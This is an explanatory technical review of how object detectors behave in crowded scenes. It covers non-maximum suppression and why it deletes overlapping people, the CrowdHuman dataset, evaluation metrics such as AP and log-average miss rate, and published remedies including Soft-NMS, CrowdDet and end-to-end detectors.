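# How object detectors behave in scenes crowded with people, vehicles and animals

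## How object detectors work and what crowding changes

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry on the list has a box around the object, a class name such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians, and growers use them to guide harvesting machines. The detector usually runs early in a larger system, so errors in its list carry over into later steps, such as a head count or a braking decision.

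Most of the published evidence on detectors comes from everyday photographs with few objects in them. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) count an average of seven labelled objects per image in COCO, the dataset researchers use most, and 63 in the fullest training image. A railway platform or a flock of sheep can contain many times that number. How a detector fails in such scenes depends on how it produces its list of objects.

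### From pixels to candidate boxes

Suppose a street photograph of 640 by 480 pixels shows four people. A and B walk together, with B half a step behind A, so their outlines overlap. C waits alone at the kerb. D is far down the road and only a few pixels tall. The photograph also shows a post that looks a little like a person.

The classic detectors begin by generating far more boxes than there are objects. A network called the backbone, which its developers have usually trained beforehand to classify whole images, turns the pixels into feature maps: grids of numbers that describe the visual content at each position. The detector then lays template boxes of many sizes and shapes, called anchors, over these grids. Faster R-CNN, a detector that works in two stages, gives each anchor a score for how likely it is to hold any object at all, and passes on only the best. RetinaNet works in one stage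 and passes on every anchor. For an image of this size that means 1,000 candidates from Faster R-CNN and 163,206 from RetinaNet, according to Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*

Two small networks process each candidate box. The regressor shifts and resizes the box to fit the object more tightly, and the classifier scores it for every class and for "background", meaning nothing of interest. The detector then discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and the best box on a distant object scores 0.10, the detector loses that object at this step.

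Each remaining person still has several boxes. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *Learning non-maximum suppression*, explain that the classifier scores each box separately, and two boxes that overlap heavily get almost the same score because they contain almost the same pixels. Training makes this worse because it usually counts boxes slightly off the object as correct examples too. A later step has to reduce each cluster of boxes to one.

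### Non-maximum suppression

That step needs a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, it is (1 − d)/(1 + d). A shift of one third gives an IoU of 0.5. In a crowd, the boxes of two people of the same apparent height therefore have an IoU above 0.5 if they are offset sideways by less than a third of a box width.

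Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to thin the list. The common version is greedy, in the sense that it never revisits a decision. *FeatureNMS* (2020) sets out the steps, which run separately for each class:

1. Sort all boxes by confidence score and start an empty final list.
2. Take the highest-scoring box that remains.
3. Compare it with every box on the final list. If its IoU with each of them is below a set limit, often 0.5, add it to the list. Otherwise delete it.
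4. Repeat until no boxes remain.

Here is the street image again, with invented scores. Every box on A, B and C is 60 pixels wide, and boxes that overlap share the same height. B's box starts 15 pixels to the right of A's.

| Box | What it covers | Score | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.95 | kept | kept |
| A2 | A again, 5 pixels to the right | 0.90 | deleted | deleted |
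| B1 | B | 0.85 | deleted | kept |
| C1 | C | 0.80 | kept | kept |
| C2 | C again, 15 pixels to the right | 0.70 | deleted | kept |
| P1 | the post | 0.60 | kept | kept |

B1 and A1 share a strip 45 pixels wide and together span 75, so their IoU is 0.6. C2 and C1 also have an IoU of 0.6. The lower-scoring box marks a different person in the first pair and is a duplicate in the second, but NMS cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only boxes and scores. A limit of 0.5 deletes both the duplicate and the correct box for the other person, and a limit of 0.7 keeps both. Hosang and colleagues conclude that when objects are close together, greedy NMS either loses correct boxes or leaves duplicates, whatever the limit. When objects are far apart, a strict limit can remove duplicates without deleting neighbouring objects' boxes.

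The comparisons in NMS also take time. *Keypoint Density-based Region Proposal for Fine-Grained Object Detection and Classification* (2016) states that the running time grows with the square of the number of regions, so ten times as many boxes can mean a hundred times as many comparisons. The same paper calls NMS very fast, which is true for a few hundred boxes. The running time matters only when a great many boxes pass the confidence threshold.

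### Query slots and sequential output

Hosang and colleagues argued in 2017 that a detector could do without NMS if training penalised it for detecting an object twice and if it processed neighbouring boxes jointly. Carion and colleagues' DETR, short for Detection Transformer, meets both conditions. It has a fixed number of query slots, 100 in their main experiments, and each slot outputs either one object or "no object". During training, an algorithm finds the best overall one-to-one pairing between slots and labelled objects, judged by the class scores and the fit of the boxes. An unpaired slot is trained to output "no object", even if its box fits a person well, because another slot is already paired with that person. The slots also exchange information through several layers of the network before producing their outputs.

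Carion and colleagues tested whether this replaces NMS by adding NMS back after each layer. NMS improved the results after the first layer, where slots have not yet exchanged information about their outputs, but made them slightly worse after the last layers because it deleted correct boxes. So the model had learned to separate duplicates from neighbours somewhat better than an overlap limit can, at least on COCO. The drawback is that the number of slots is fixed, and a crowded enough scene can contain more objects than there are slots.

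The remaining design writes the list of objects one piece at a time. Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Pix2seq*, trained a model to produce objects the way a language model produces words. For each object, four tokens (the units such a model writes) give the edges of the box and a fifth gives the class. A special token ends the list. *Improving Token-based Object Detection with Video* (2025) gives the length as 5n + 1 tokens for n objects, which is 21 for the four people in the street and 1,501 for a crowd of 300. The model produces each token from the image and all the tokens before it, so earlier boxes can influence later ones and the model doesn't need NMS. But it can end the list too early or write the same object more than once.

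### How researchers score the list

To score a detector, researchers compare its final list of boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. They commonly start with the highest-scoring box and work down, pairing each with the labelled object it overlaps most if the IoU is at least 0.5. This IoU threshold is separate from the one used in NMS, although the two are often set to the same number. A paired box is a true positive. An unpaired box is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has one, as *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) specifies for its street images. An unpaired labelled object is a false negative, or missed object.

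In a crowd, small differences between versions of this rule start to matter. Suppose a detector reported A1 and A2 but nothing for B. A2 overlaps A's label by 0.85 and B's by 0.71. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, describes a rule that gives a box to the best-overlapping label still free, which would credit this detector with finding B. Under the rule in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection for driving, A2 belongs to A and counts as a false positive. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, acknowledge that greedy pairing can go wrong in crowded scenes but report that the effect is minor in practice. The driving dataset they introduced averaged only about 1.4 labels per frame, so this finding may not hold in dense crowds.

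Two simple ratios summarise the result:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

With the NMS limit at 0.5, three boxes remain in the street image and two are correct, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. With the limit at 0.7, five boxes remain and three are correct, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Raising the limit keeps a correct box for one more person, but also keeps a duplicate.

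Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, and average precision (AP) removes that dependence. To compute it, one goes down the list of boxes from highest score to lowest, records precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the resulting curve. AP is 0.50 with the stricter limit and 0.75 with the looser one. The duplicate and the post don't lower AP here, because they score below every correct box. A confident mistake would: if the post had scored 0.90, AP with the looser limit would fall to about 0.6. COCO's main metric averages AP over classes and over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so placing boxes more exactly also raises it.

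Pedestrian researchers mostly use the log-average miss rate. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. One lowers the confidence threshold until the detector makes a given number of false positives per image, reads off the miss rate, and repeats this at nine rates f, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1:

log-average miss rate = exp( (1/9) Σ ln miss rate(f) )

The summary score is the geometric mean of nine miss rates. On a single image, the first eight rates allow no false positives and the ninth allows one. The score is 50% with the stricter NMS limit and 25% with the looser one. If the post scores 0.90, only A1 ranks above the first mistake, so the miss rate is 75% at the first eight points and 25% at the ninth, and the summary score rises to 66%. Real tests use thousands of images but give confident mistakes the same weight.

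Dollár and colleagues prefer this measure for driving because the number of false alarms a car can tolerate per image doesn't depend on how many pedestrians are in view. The measure therefore penalizes detectors heavily on crowded images. In an image of 100 people, a single duplicate detection reaches the limit at the most lenient of the nine rates, which is one false alarm per image.

The same paper uses ignore regions for groups whose members the annotators could not label individually. The number of boxes a detector places there does not affect its score. This is a fair solution to missing labels, but it can exclude the most tightly packed part of an image from the score.

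### Density, crowding, occlusion and size

People use "crowded" for several conditions that often occur together. Density is the number of labelled objects in the image. Crowding is how close together they are or how much they overlap. Occlusion means that something in front hides part of an object. Small size is measured in pixels. Borji uses COCO's size classes, in which an object is small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, while Dollár and colleagues sort pedestrians by height and call anyone 30 pixels tall or less "far".

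Density and crowding don't always occur together. Three hundred sheep spread over a hillside make a dense image with no crowding. A couple embracing on an empty street are heavily crowded, although the image contains only two people. Dollár and colleagues' driving footage shows that occlusion can be common even when density is low. About half of its frames contain no pedestrians, yet over 70% of the pedestrians are partly hidden in at least one frame.

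A pedestrian behind a parked car and one behind another pedestrian also pose different problems. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, used pixel-by-pixel labels of German street scenes to separate the two. In the validation images of CityPersons, a widely used pedestrian test, they found 438 people behind other people, 364 behind things such as cars and signs or cut off by the image edge, and 130 behind both. A car in front hides part of the pedestrian but doesn't add another "person" box. Only a person in front adds a similar box of the same class almost on top of the pedestrian's, and that is the arrangement in which NMS deletes real objects.

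Occlusion of any kind makes detectors miss more objects. Feifel and colleagues collected published results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. The log-average miss rate was 9 to 11% for people at least 65% visible and 33 to 53% for less visible people, for whom they list figures from nine of the ten detectors. Everyone in both groups was at least 50 pixels tall, so very small size cannot account for the gap. But the standard "heavy occlusion" group mixes people hidden behind other people with people hidden behind cars, so a high miss rate there is not by itself evidence of a crowd effect.

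NMS handles dense scenes quite well when the objects don't overlap, but density still fills query slots and lengthens sequential output.

### Where a detector loses an object

A missing box looks the same from outside whatever caused it. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues therefore traced each missed object back through the detector to the point where it disappeared. They ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO's validation images, which hold 36,335 labelled objects, and counted an object as found if it had a box of the right class with a score of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The misses fell into five groups:

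| Name of the mechanism | What happened | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | no candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | a candidate fitted, but adjustment moved it off | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | a box fitted, but no object class scored high enough | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | a box fitted, but only a wrong class scored high enough | 12.2% | 9.5% |
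| Classifier calibration | a correct box existed, but NMS deleted it | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In the street image, D belongs under background classification if some candidate fitted it, and B belongs under classifier calibration. The term "classifier calibration" is a little misleading for B. Miller and colleagues meant it for a badly placed box that outscores a better one on the same object, but their procedure counts any object that had a correct and confident enough box before NMS and none afterwards. That includes a person whose box NMS deleted in favour of a neighbour's, and the figures do not separate the two cases.

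Seven per cent of the misses comes to about 740 objects for Faster R-CNN, or one labelled object in fifty. Finding the share in crowds would require running the same analysis on crowded images, because COCO is sparse and the shares vary with the images. On ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, the same group made up around 13% of the misses for both detectors. In footage from robots underground, background classification alone accounted for 83 to 95%.

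The reasons for missed objects also vary with object size. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues repeated the analysis on five image collections and found that the objects lost at the proposal and regressor stages were mostly small. Larger objects were more prone to confusion between classes. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because large boxes include parts of other objects, such as the chairs around a table. A detector could therefore miss the same number of objects in a distant crowd as in a near one, but for different reasons.

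The five groups describe detectors that start from anchors. DETR and Pix2Seq can also miss objects in other ways: DETR when no slot returns the object, and Pix2Seq when its list of objects ends before the model has written that one.

### The errors that crowds can produce

- Missed: a real object ends up with no matching box, because the classifier took it for background, NMS deleted its box, or the output ran out.
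- Merged: one box stands for two or more neighbours. *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* (2015) uses the word for what NMS does to correct boxes when its limit is too low.
- Duplicated: one object has several boxes, which inflates a count even when the detector has found everyone.
- Misplaced: the box is near the object but overlaps it too little. A box of the right size that sits more than a third of its width to one side counts both as a false positive and as a missed object.
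- Late: the list is right but arrives after the moment of use, because NMS had too many boxes to compare or a sequential detector had too many tokens to write.

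## The CrowdHuman test and the suppression of overlapping people

COCO has so few heavily overlapping people that a detector can miss most of them and still score well. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the Chinese computer vision company Megvii, introduced a test made of crowded photographs. Most later methods for separating overlapping people report results on this test, so it provides the best evidence of how many people NMS deletes and how many a detector misses for other reasons.

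### Photographs chosen for overlap

Shao and colleagues wrote about 150 search phrases, such as "friends at a party" and "students playing basketball", and collected at most 500 images for each from Google's image search. The phrases covered more than 40 cities. This gave them about 60,000 images. They removed those with few people or little overlap between people and kept about 25,000. They put 15,000 into the training set, 4,370 into the validation set and 5,000 into a test set whose labels they withhold. Nearly all the results below come from the validation set.

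Annotators drew three boxes for each person. The full-body box covers the whole person, including hidden parts whose position the annotator had to guess. The visible-body box covers only the parts in view, and the third box covers the head. At least one other annotator checked each label. Annotators gave statues and similar objects a separate label that keeps them out of the scoring. CrowdHuman also leaves some areas of images unscored. The training images contain 99,227 of these ignore regions, or between six and seven per image.

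Researchers usually score the full-body boxes, which makes the test harder. When one person stands behind another, their full-body boxes may nearly coincide even though their visible parts hardly overlap.

Shao and colleagues compare their training images with three earlier datasets. Caltech, which Dollár and colleagues introduced, and CityPersons both come from cameras on cars. The COCO column covers only images that contain people.

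| | Caltech | CityPersons | COCO | CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 42,782 | 2,975 | 64,115 | 15,000 |
| Labelled people | 13,674 | 19,238 | 257,252 | 339,565 |
| People per image | 0.32 | 6.47 | 4.01 | 22.64 |
| Images with 20 or more people | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Pairs per image with IoU above 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 9.02 |
| Pairs per image with IoU above 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 2.40 |
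| Pairs per image with IoU above 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

COCO's figure of zero for images with 20 or more people is partly due to COCO giving a large group a single label. CrowdHuman has 3.5 times as many people per image as CityPersons but 7.5 times as many pairs with an IoU above 0.5, so each person is about twice as likely to overlap heavily with someone else.

Most CrowdHuman images contain fewer people than the average of 22.6. More than a quarter contain fewer than ten, and the median is between 10 and 19. The dataset is a good test for groups and busy streets, but it has far fewer scenes in which hundreds of people fill the frame.

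### Baseline scores and transfer between datasets

The main baseline is a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid network (FPN), which combines feature maps at several resolutions so that the detector can find both near and distant people. Shao and colleagues trained and tested it separately on each dataset. Its log-average miss rate was 50.42% on CrowdHuman, 14.81% on CityPersons and 10.08% on Caltech.

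Crowding explains only part of this gap. The CityPersons and Caltech results cover only the standard "reasonable" subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden pedestrians. CrowdHuman has no such filter, and about 38% of its people are more than 70% hidden. The miss rate also allows the same number of false positives per image on every dataset, although an average CrowdHuman image contains 70 times as many people as a Caltech frame. AP has no per-image limit, and the gap in AP is much smaller, with 84.95% on CrowdHuman, 94.35% on CityPersons and 89.95% on Caltech.

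A second baseline, RetinaNet, found more of the people in CrowdHuman than the FPN did, with a recall of 93.80% against 90.24%. But its miss rate was far worse, at 63.33%, because it gave more of its mistakes high scores. Higher recall also comes with a worse miss rate in many of the later results.

Shao and colleagues then tested the FPN on datasets it had not been trained on:

| Trained on | Miss rate on Caltech | Miss rate on CityPersons | AP on CityPersons |
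|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 10.08% | 45.52% | 65.87% |
| CityPersons | 14.69% | 14.81% | 94.35% |
| CrowdHuman | 8.81% | 21.18% | 98.10% |
| CrowdHuman, then the tested dataset | 3.46% | 10.67% | 95.58% |

Detectors transfer better from dense scenes to sparse ones than the other way round. A detector trained on Caltech, whose frames are sparse, has three times the miss rate on CityPersons of one trained on CityPersons itself. When tested on Caltech, a detector trained on CityPersons has a miss rate less than five points higher than one trained on Caltech, and a detector trained only on CrowdHuman does better than the one trained on Caltech.

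The datasets differ in how many different people they show as well as in density, so comparing them doesn't establish that detectors trained on sparse scenes never learn to separate people. Caltech's images are video frames that repeatedly show the same 1,273 people, while CityPersons has 19,238 different people and CrowdHuman has 339,565.

Overlap also seems unlikely to be the main cause. The Caltech-trained detector never found 12.8% of the pedestrians in the CityPersons test, at any confidence threshold. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 108 of the 1,579 people in that test, or 6.8%, overlap another person with an IoU above 0.5. Even if the detector missed all of them, they would make up only about half of the people it never found. The narrow range of people and places in Caltech probably matters at least as much as its low density.

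The detector trained on CrowdHuman had a higher AP on CityPersons than the one trained on CityPersons itself, but also a higher miss rate. It must therefore have found more pedestrians while making more mistakes with high confidence. Some of these mistakes may come from how annotators drew the boxes. Every full-body box in CityPersons is 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, whereas CrowdHuman's boxes follow the person's pose. A detector trained on CrowdHuman can therefore give a real pedestrian a high score but draw a box that doesn't fit the CityPersons label. Further training on CityPersons halved the miss rate, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

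### How many people NMS can delete

At a limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one of two equal boxes if their sideways offset is less than a third of their width, as the formula for shifted boxes implies. For any limit t, box width w and offset s, the lower-scoring box disappears when

s < w (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The critical offset is w/4 at a limit of 0.6 and w/9 at 0.8. In CityPersons' proportions, the box of a person 1.7 metres tall is about 70 centimetres wide, so a limit of 0.5 deletes one of two such boxes if their centres appear less than 23 centimetres apart. Adults standing shoulder to shoulder are farther apart than that, so the risk is greatest for people who stand partly behind one another as seen from the camera.

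Raising the overlap limit keeps more of the correct boxes for overlapping people but also lets more duplicates through. Chu and colleagues measured this trade-off on CrowdHuman with their own FPN baseline. Besides AP and the miss rate, they report the Jaccard index (higher is better), which measures how well the reported boxes match the labelled people at the best confidence threshold.

| NMS limit | Log-average miss rate | AP | Jaccard index |
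|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48.5% | 72.3% | 69.6% |
| 0.4 | 44.6% | 80.7% | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 85.8% | 79.8% |
| 0.6 | 45.4% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.7 | 56.5% | 87.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.8 | 68.5% | 82.8% | 62.6% |

AP is best with an NMS limit of 0.6, while the other two measures are best at 0.5. The miss rate is nearly 14 points worse at 0.7 than at 0.5. NMS deletes fewer correct detections at 0.7, but it also leaves more confident duplicates, which use up the false positives that the measure allows. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) reports that a well-trained Faster R-CNN with an NMS limit of 0.7 left about 50,000 surplus boxes with scores above 0.5, in validation images that contain 99,481 people.

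The density figures give an upper bound on the share of people NMS would delete if every box were perfect. NMS deletes a person only when their box overlaps the box of someone it keeps by more than the limit, so each such pair loses at most one person. With an average of 2.4 pairs above 0.5 among 22.6 people per image, a limit of 0.5 deletes at most 11% of people.

Huang, Ge and colleagues tested this case by giving every person in the validation set an exact box with a score of 1.0, putting the boxes in random order and applying NMS. At the usual overlap limit of 0.5, NMS kept 90,232 of the 99,481 boxes, so even a perfect detector would lose 9.3% of the people. At a limit of 0.7, NMS deleted about 1% of the boxes.

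Real detectors lose about twice as many. At the confidence threshold with the best Jaccard index, Chu and colleagues' baseline missed 19,096 people, or 19.2%. They divided the people into those who overlap someone else with an IoU above 0.5 and those who do not:

| | People | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping someone above 0.5 | 20,816 | 64.9% | 7,311 |
| Everyone else | 78,665 | 85.0% | 11,785 |

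Heavy overlap more than doubles a person's chance of being missed, from 15% to 35%. But most people are not heavily overlapped, and they account for 62% of the misses. The classifier may have classified these missed people as background, for example because they were too small or hidden by a wall or a car.

NMS may still have deleted some of them. CrowdHuman has 4.89 pairs of people per image with an IoU above 0.4, and half of those pairs lie between 0.4 and 0.5. If the detector places the two boxes of such a pair slightly too close together, their IoU can exceed the 0.5 limit even though the IoU of the labelled boxes does not. The 11% ceiling therefore holds only if the detector's boxes are exact.

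Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, tested how many missed people a better final step can recover from an unchanged Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. On 319 CrowdHuman images with 7,246 labelled visible bodies, the detector found 5,684 people in its normal output. They then returned to up to 1,000 candidate boxes per image, some with scores as low as 0.005. A small classifier, trained on other CrowdHuman images, rescored each candidate using its class probabilities, its shape and position, and its agreement with the detector's normal output. NMS then ran on the new scores.

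The new procedure found 6,004 people with almost the same number of unmatched boxes. It found 430 people the detector had missed but lost 110 the detector had found. The net gain of 320 is about a fifth of the people originally missed. Plain NMS on the wider pool of candidates, with a confidence threshold chosen on labelled CrowdHuman images, recovered 118 without learned scores.

Zhou and Jia also tried a classifier that used different information, mainly statistics about neighbouring candidates, and it found 6,002 people. The two methods gave such similar results that the candidates seem to contain little more for this kind of rescoring to use, though this doesn't rule out a better method. The gain also did not carry over to every image source. On 256 photographs from another collection, the new procedure found 933 people and the unchanged detector found 942.

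### Changing the suppression rule

The simplest remedy is to lower a box's score instead of deleting the box. Soft-NMS, from 2017, does this for boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. If it cuts the score by a fraction equal to the IoU, B's correct box in the street image used earlier drops from 0.85 to 0.34, because it overlaps A's by 0.6. B's box stays on the list, but so does the duplicate on C, at 0.28.

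In Chu and colleagues' test, Soft-NMS raised AP from 85.8% to 88.2% but did not change the miss rate or the Jaccard index. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, it found the same number of people as plain NMS, because the extra boxes it keeps end up with scores below the threshold. Soft-NMS therefore helps applications that can use low-confidence boxes, but does not improve a head count with a strict threshold.

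Adaptive-NMS, from 2019, uses a higher overlap limit where people stand closer together. An extra branch of the network estimates the density around each box. Its developers reported that on CrowdHuman, AP rose from 83.1% to 84.7% and the miss rate fell from 52.4% to 49.7%. Chu and colleagues cite these figures but warn that the baseline was weaker than theirs.

One objection is that the network has to estimate density well, which is hard. Huang, Ge and colleagues add that even a correct estimate describes how much the real people overlap, while NMS compares the predicted boxes, which may overlap more. *NOH-NMS* (2020) points out that different positions around the same person can need different limits. If someone has a close neighbour on the left and nobody on the right, a high limit keeps the neighbour's box but also keeps duplicates on the right. NOH-NMS therefore predicts where nearby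 people are and uses those predictions in the suppression step.

*Boosting Detection in Crowd Analysis via Underutilized Output Features* (2023) applies the adaptive idea to regions of the image. For each region of a training image, a search tries a range of NMS limits and records the one that best balances precision and recall. A small network learns to predict these limits for new images. The same limit still applies to every pair of boxes in a region, so this method cannot solve the problem of the person with a neighbour on only one side.

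Huang, Ge and colleagues' detector predicts two boxes for each person, one for the full body and one for the visible part, and NMS compares the visible-part boxes instead of the full-body boxes. In one of their examples, the full-body boxes of two people have an IoU of 0.63, while the visible-part boxes have an IoU of only 0.18. A limit of 0.5 then keeps both people and still removes duplicates, since two detections of the same person also have similar visible-part boxes.

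With the same paired-box detector, the new rule raised recall from 88.61% to 93.33% and AP from 85.60% to 89.29%. The miss rate improved by less than a point, from 44.20% to 43.35%. In a simpler version of the detector, which placed the visible boxes less accurately, the new rule raised AP but slightly worsened the miss rate. The method also needs training images with visible-body labels, which many datasets lack.

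### Changing what the detector learns

Repulsion loss acts during training, before NMS. It adds a penalty when a predicted box meant for one person shifts onto another, which discourages boxes that fall between two people and match neither. When Huang, Ge and colleagues added it to their baseline, the miss rate fell from 46.28% to 45.69% and AP rose from 84.91% to 85.64%.

The small gain is understandable, because a penalty for misplaced boxes cannot prevent NMS from deleting people whose boxes are in the right place. In the experiment with exact boxes, NMS deleted 9.3% of people.

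Chu and colleagues proposed a more basic change with their detector, CrowdDet. An ordinary detector assigns each candidate box to one person. When two people overlap almost completely, the candidates around them contain nearly the same pixels, yet the detector must learn to predict one person from some candidates and the other person from the rest. CrowdDet can predict both people from every candidate.

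Each candidate produces K predictions, with K = 2 in their experiments. During training, the labels for a candidate are all the people it overlaps with an IoU of at least 0.5. If there is only one, a "background" label fills the other place. Because the order of the two predictions has no meaning, the training loss is the smallest one that any pairing of predictions and labels can give:

L = min over π of Σₖ [ L_class(cₖ, g_π(k)) + L_box(bₖ, g_π(k)) ]

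Here cₖ and bₖ are the class scores and the box of prediction k, and π is one way of assigning the labels g to the predictions. With K = 2 there are two assignments to compare.

NMS then needs one extra rule, that a box can never delete another box from the same candidate. Chu and colleagues call this Set NMS. In the street image, one candidate would produce boxes for both A and B, and both boxes would survive despite their IoU of 0.6. If a second candidate nearby also produced boxes for A and B, NMS would delete them because they overlap the first candidate's boxes for the same people.

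Set NMS and the use of two predictions per candidate depend on each other. Making two predictions per candidate with ordinary NMS raised AP from 85.8% to 87.4%. Switching to Set NMS raised it to 90.3%, and an optional second round of prediction raised it to 90.7%. Over the same steps, the miss rate fell from 42.9% to 41.4%.

Most of the additional people CrowdDet found were heavily overlapping, the case it was designed for. It found 74.6% of people with heavy overlap, up from 64.9%, and 86.1% of the rest, up from 85.0%. On CityPersons it found 96 of the 108 heavily overlapping people, compared with 64 for the baseline. AP on COCO also rose by one point, so the second prediction does not appear to hurt detection in sparse scenes. The limit of two people per candidate rarely matters on CrowdHuman, where Shao and colleagues count only 0.03 groups of three per image that overlap one another above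 0.5. The limit could matter more in a tightly packed crowd.

Chu and colleagues also tested two networks that learn to remove duplicates by comparing boxes. One was the learned NMS that Hosang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Both found about 72.5% of the heavily overlapping people, nearly as many as CrowdDet, but added so many false positives that AP fell to between 80% and 82%. Chu and colleagues did not try every setting, so these results may understate what the networks can do.

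### End-to-end detectors for crowds

If NMS causes the problem, a detector that learns to report each person once should avoid the problem. This idea predates DETR. *End-to-end people detection in crowded scenes* (2015) describes a network that produces a variable number of boxes from each part of an image and trains on the whole set at once. Chu and colleagues note that the network was tested mainly on heads and still needed a step to merge boxes from neighbouring parts.

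The original DETR did badly on CrowdHuman. *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.9% AP and a 73.2% miss rate for DETR with its standard 100 query slots. Later versions with more slots and improved training did much better. In the same comparison, Deformable DETR, which examines a few selected points of the image for each slot, reaches 92.8% AP with 1,000 slots.

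Duplicates remain a problem for these detectors, and Huang, Ma and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Suppose two slots near one person are practically identical. Training pairs one of them with the person, so its score should rise, and labels the other "no object", so its score should fall. But identical slots give the same score p. Their combined loss is

L = −log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training pushes both slots towards a score of one half instead of making one confident and silencing the other. With a confidence threshold below 0.5 the person appears twice, and with a higher one not at all. Real slots are never quite identical, but they become more alike as people stand closer together.

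Their remedy adds a learned code to each slot, which the network computes from the differences between that slot and nearby slots with higher scores. Slots in almost the same place can then behave differently. With better starting positions and a simpler network, this raised AP from 92.8% to 93.6% and lowered the miss rate from 43.2% to 39.2%. The authors acknowledge that comparing slots takes more time, especially in dense scenes.

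*Order Matters* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordering step of NMS but deletes nothing. Its module starts with the most confident slot, places that slot's closest competitors directly after it, and repeats this until every slot has a position. A recurrent network then adjusts the slots in that order, carrying information forward from each step to the next. On CrowdHuman, AP rose from 46.5% to 47.6% for one detector and from 48.4% to 49.2% for another. These figures look low because they follow COCO's stricter way of computing AP, so they are not comparable with the 93.6% above.

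Wu and colleagues also tried adding NMS to the two original detectors. With a limit of 0.7 it lowered AP by 0.3 and 0.1 points, and with a limit of 0.8 it raised AP by 0.2 points for both. Carion and colleagues had similarly found on COCO that NMS makes little difference by the last layer. These results do not rule out many remaining duplicates, because duplicates with low scores have little effect on AP.

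### The best results, and why the measures disagree

Each row of the table compares a remedy with the baseline in the same set of experiments, all on CrowdHuman's full-body boxes.

| Remedy | AP | Log-average miss rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NMS | 85.8 → 88.2% | 42.9 → 42.9% | Chu and colleagues |
| Adaptive-NMS | 83.1 → 84.7% | 52.4 → 49.7% | its developers |
| Repulsion loss | 84.9 → 85.6% | 46.3 → 45.7% | Huang, Ge and colleagues |
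| Paired boxes and NMS on visible parts | 84.9 → 89.3% | 46.3 → 43.4% | Huang, Ge and colleagues |
| Two predictions per candidate (CrowdDet) | 85.8 → 90.7% | 42.9 → 41.4% | Chu and colleagues |
| Differentiated query slots | 92.8 → 93.6% | 43.2 → 39.2% | Huang, Ma and colleagues |

Comparisons down the columns are less reliable. Shao and colleagues' FPN baseline had a miss rate of 50.42%. Huang, Ge and colleagues rebuilt it and got 46.28%, and Chu and colleagues got 42.9%, all with the same basic design. That spread of 7.5 points is larger than the improvement from any remedy in the table, though AP varied by less than one point across the three versions. Unless a method and its baseline come from the same experiments, the difference between their miss rates therefore reflects training details as much as the method.

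The 93.6% AP reported by Huang, Ma and colleagues is the highest in their comparison of anchor-based and end-to-end detectors, but it may not be the overall record because they list only some published methods. Their detector does not lead on miss rate or Jaccard index. The best version of CrowdDet, which used the stronger Cascade R-CNN detector, had already reached a miss rate of 38.7% in 2020, with an AP of 90.6%, so AP rose three points in five years with no improvement in miss rate. The best Jaccard index in the comparison, 85.8%, belongs to UniHCP, a model about three times as large and trained on 33 datasets.

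This happens because the miss rate covers less of the ranked list of boxes than AP does. At its most lenient point, the miss rate allows one false positive per image. That is 4,370 false positives across the 4,370 validation images, or about 4% of the number of labelled people, and anything the detector finds after them does not count. AP covers the whole list. Huang, Ge and colleagues found that the highest-scoring false positive in an image sometimes scores above 0.9. If a new method detects a previously missed, hidden person with a score of 0.6, AP rises but the miss rate may not change.

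End-to-end detectors do better on AP and box-based ones on miss rate, and this pattern also appears outside CrowdHuman. *CrowdQuery* (2025) reports tests on STCrowd, a collection of crowded pedestrian scenes. Its end-to-end detector had the best AP, 91.4%, but the box-based CrowdDet had the best miss rate, 30.7%, which was 2.5 points lower than CrowdQuery's. All the end-to-end detectors in the comparison ended with worse miss rates than the box-based approach, and their miss rates fluctuated more during training.

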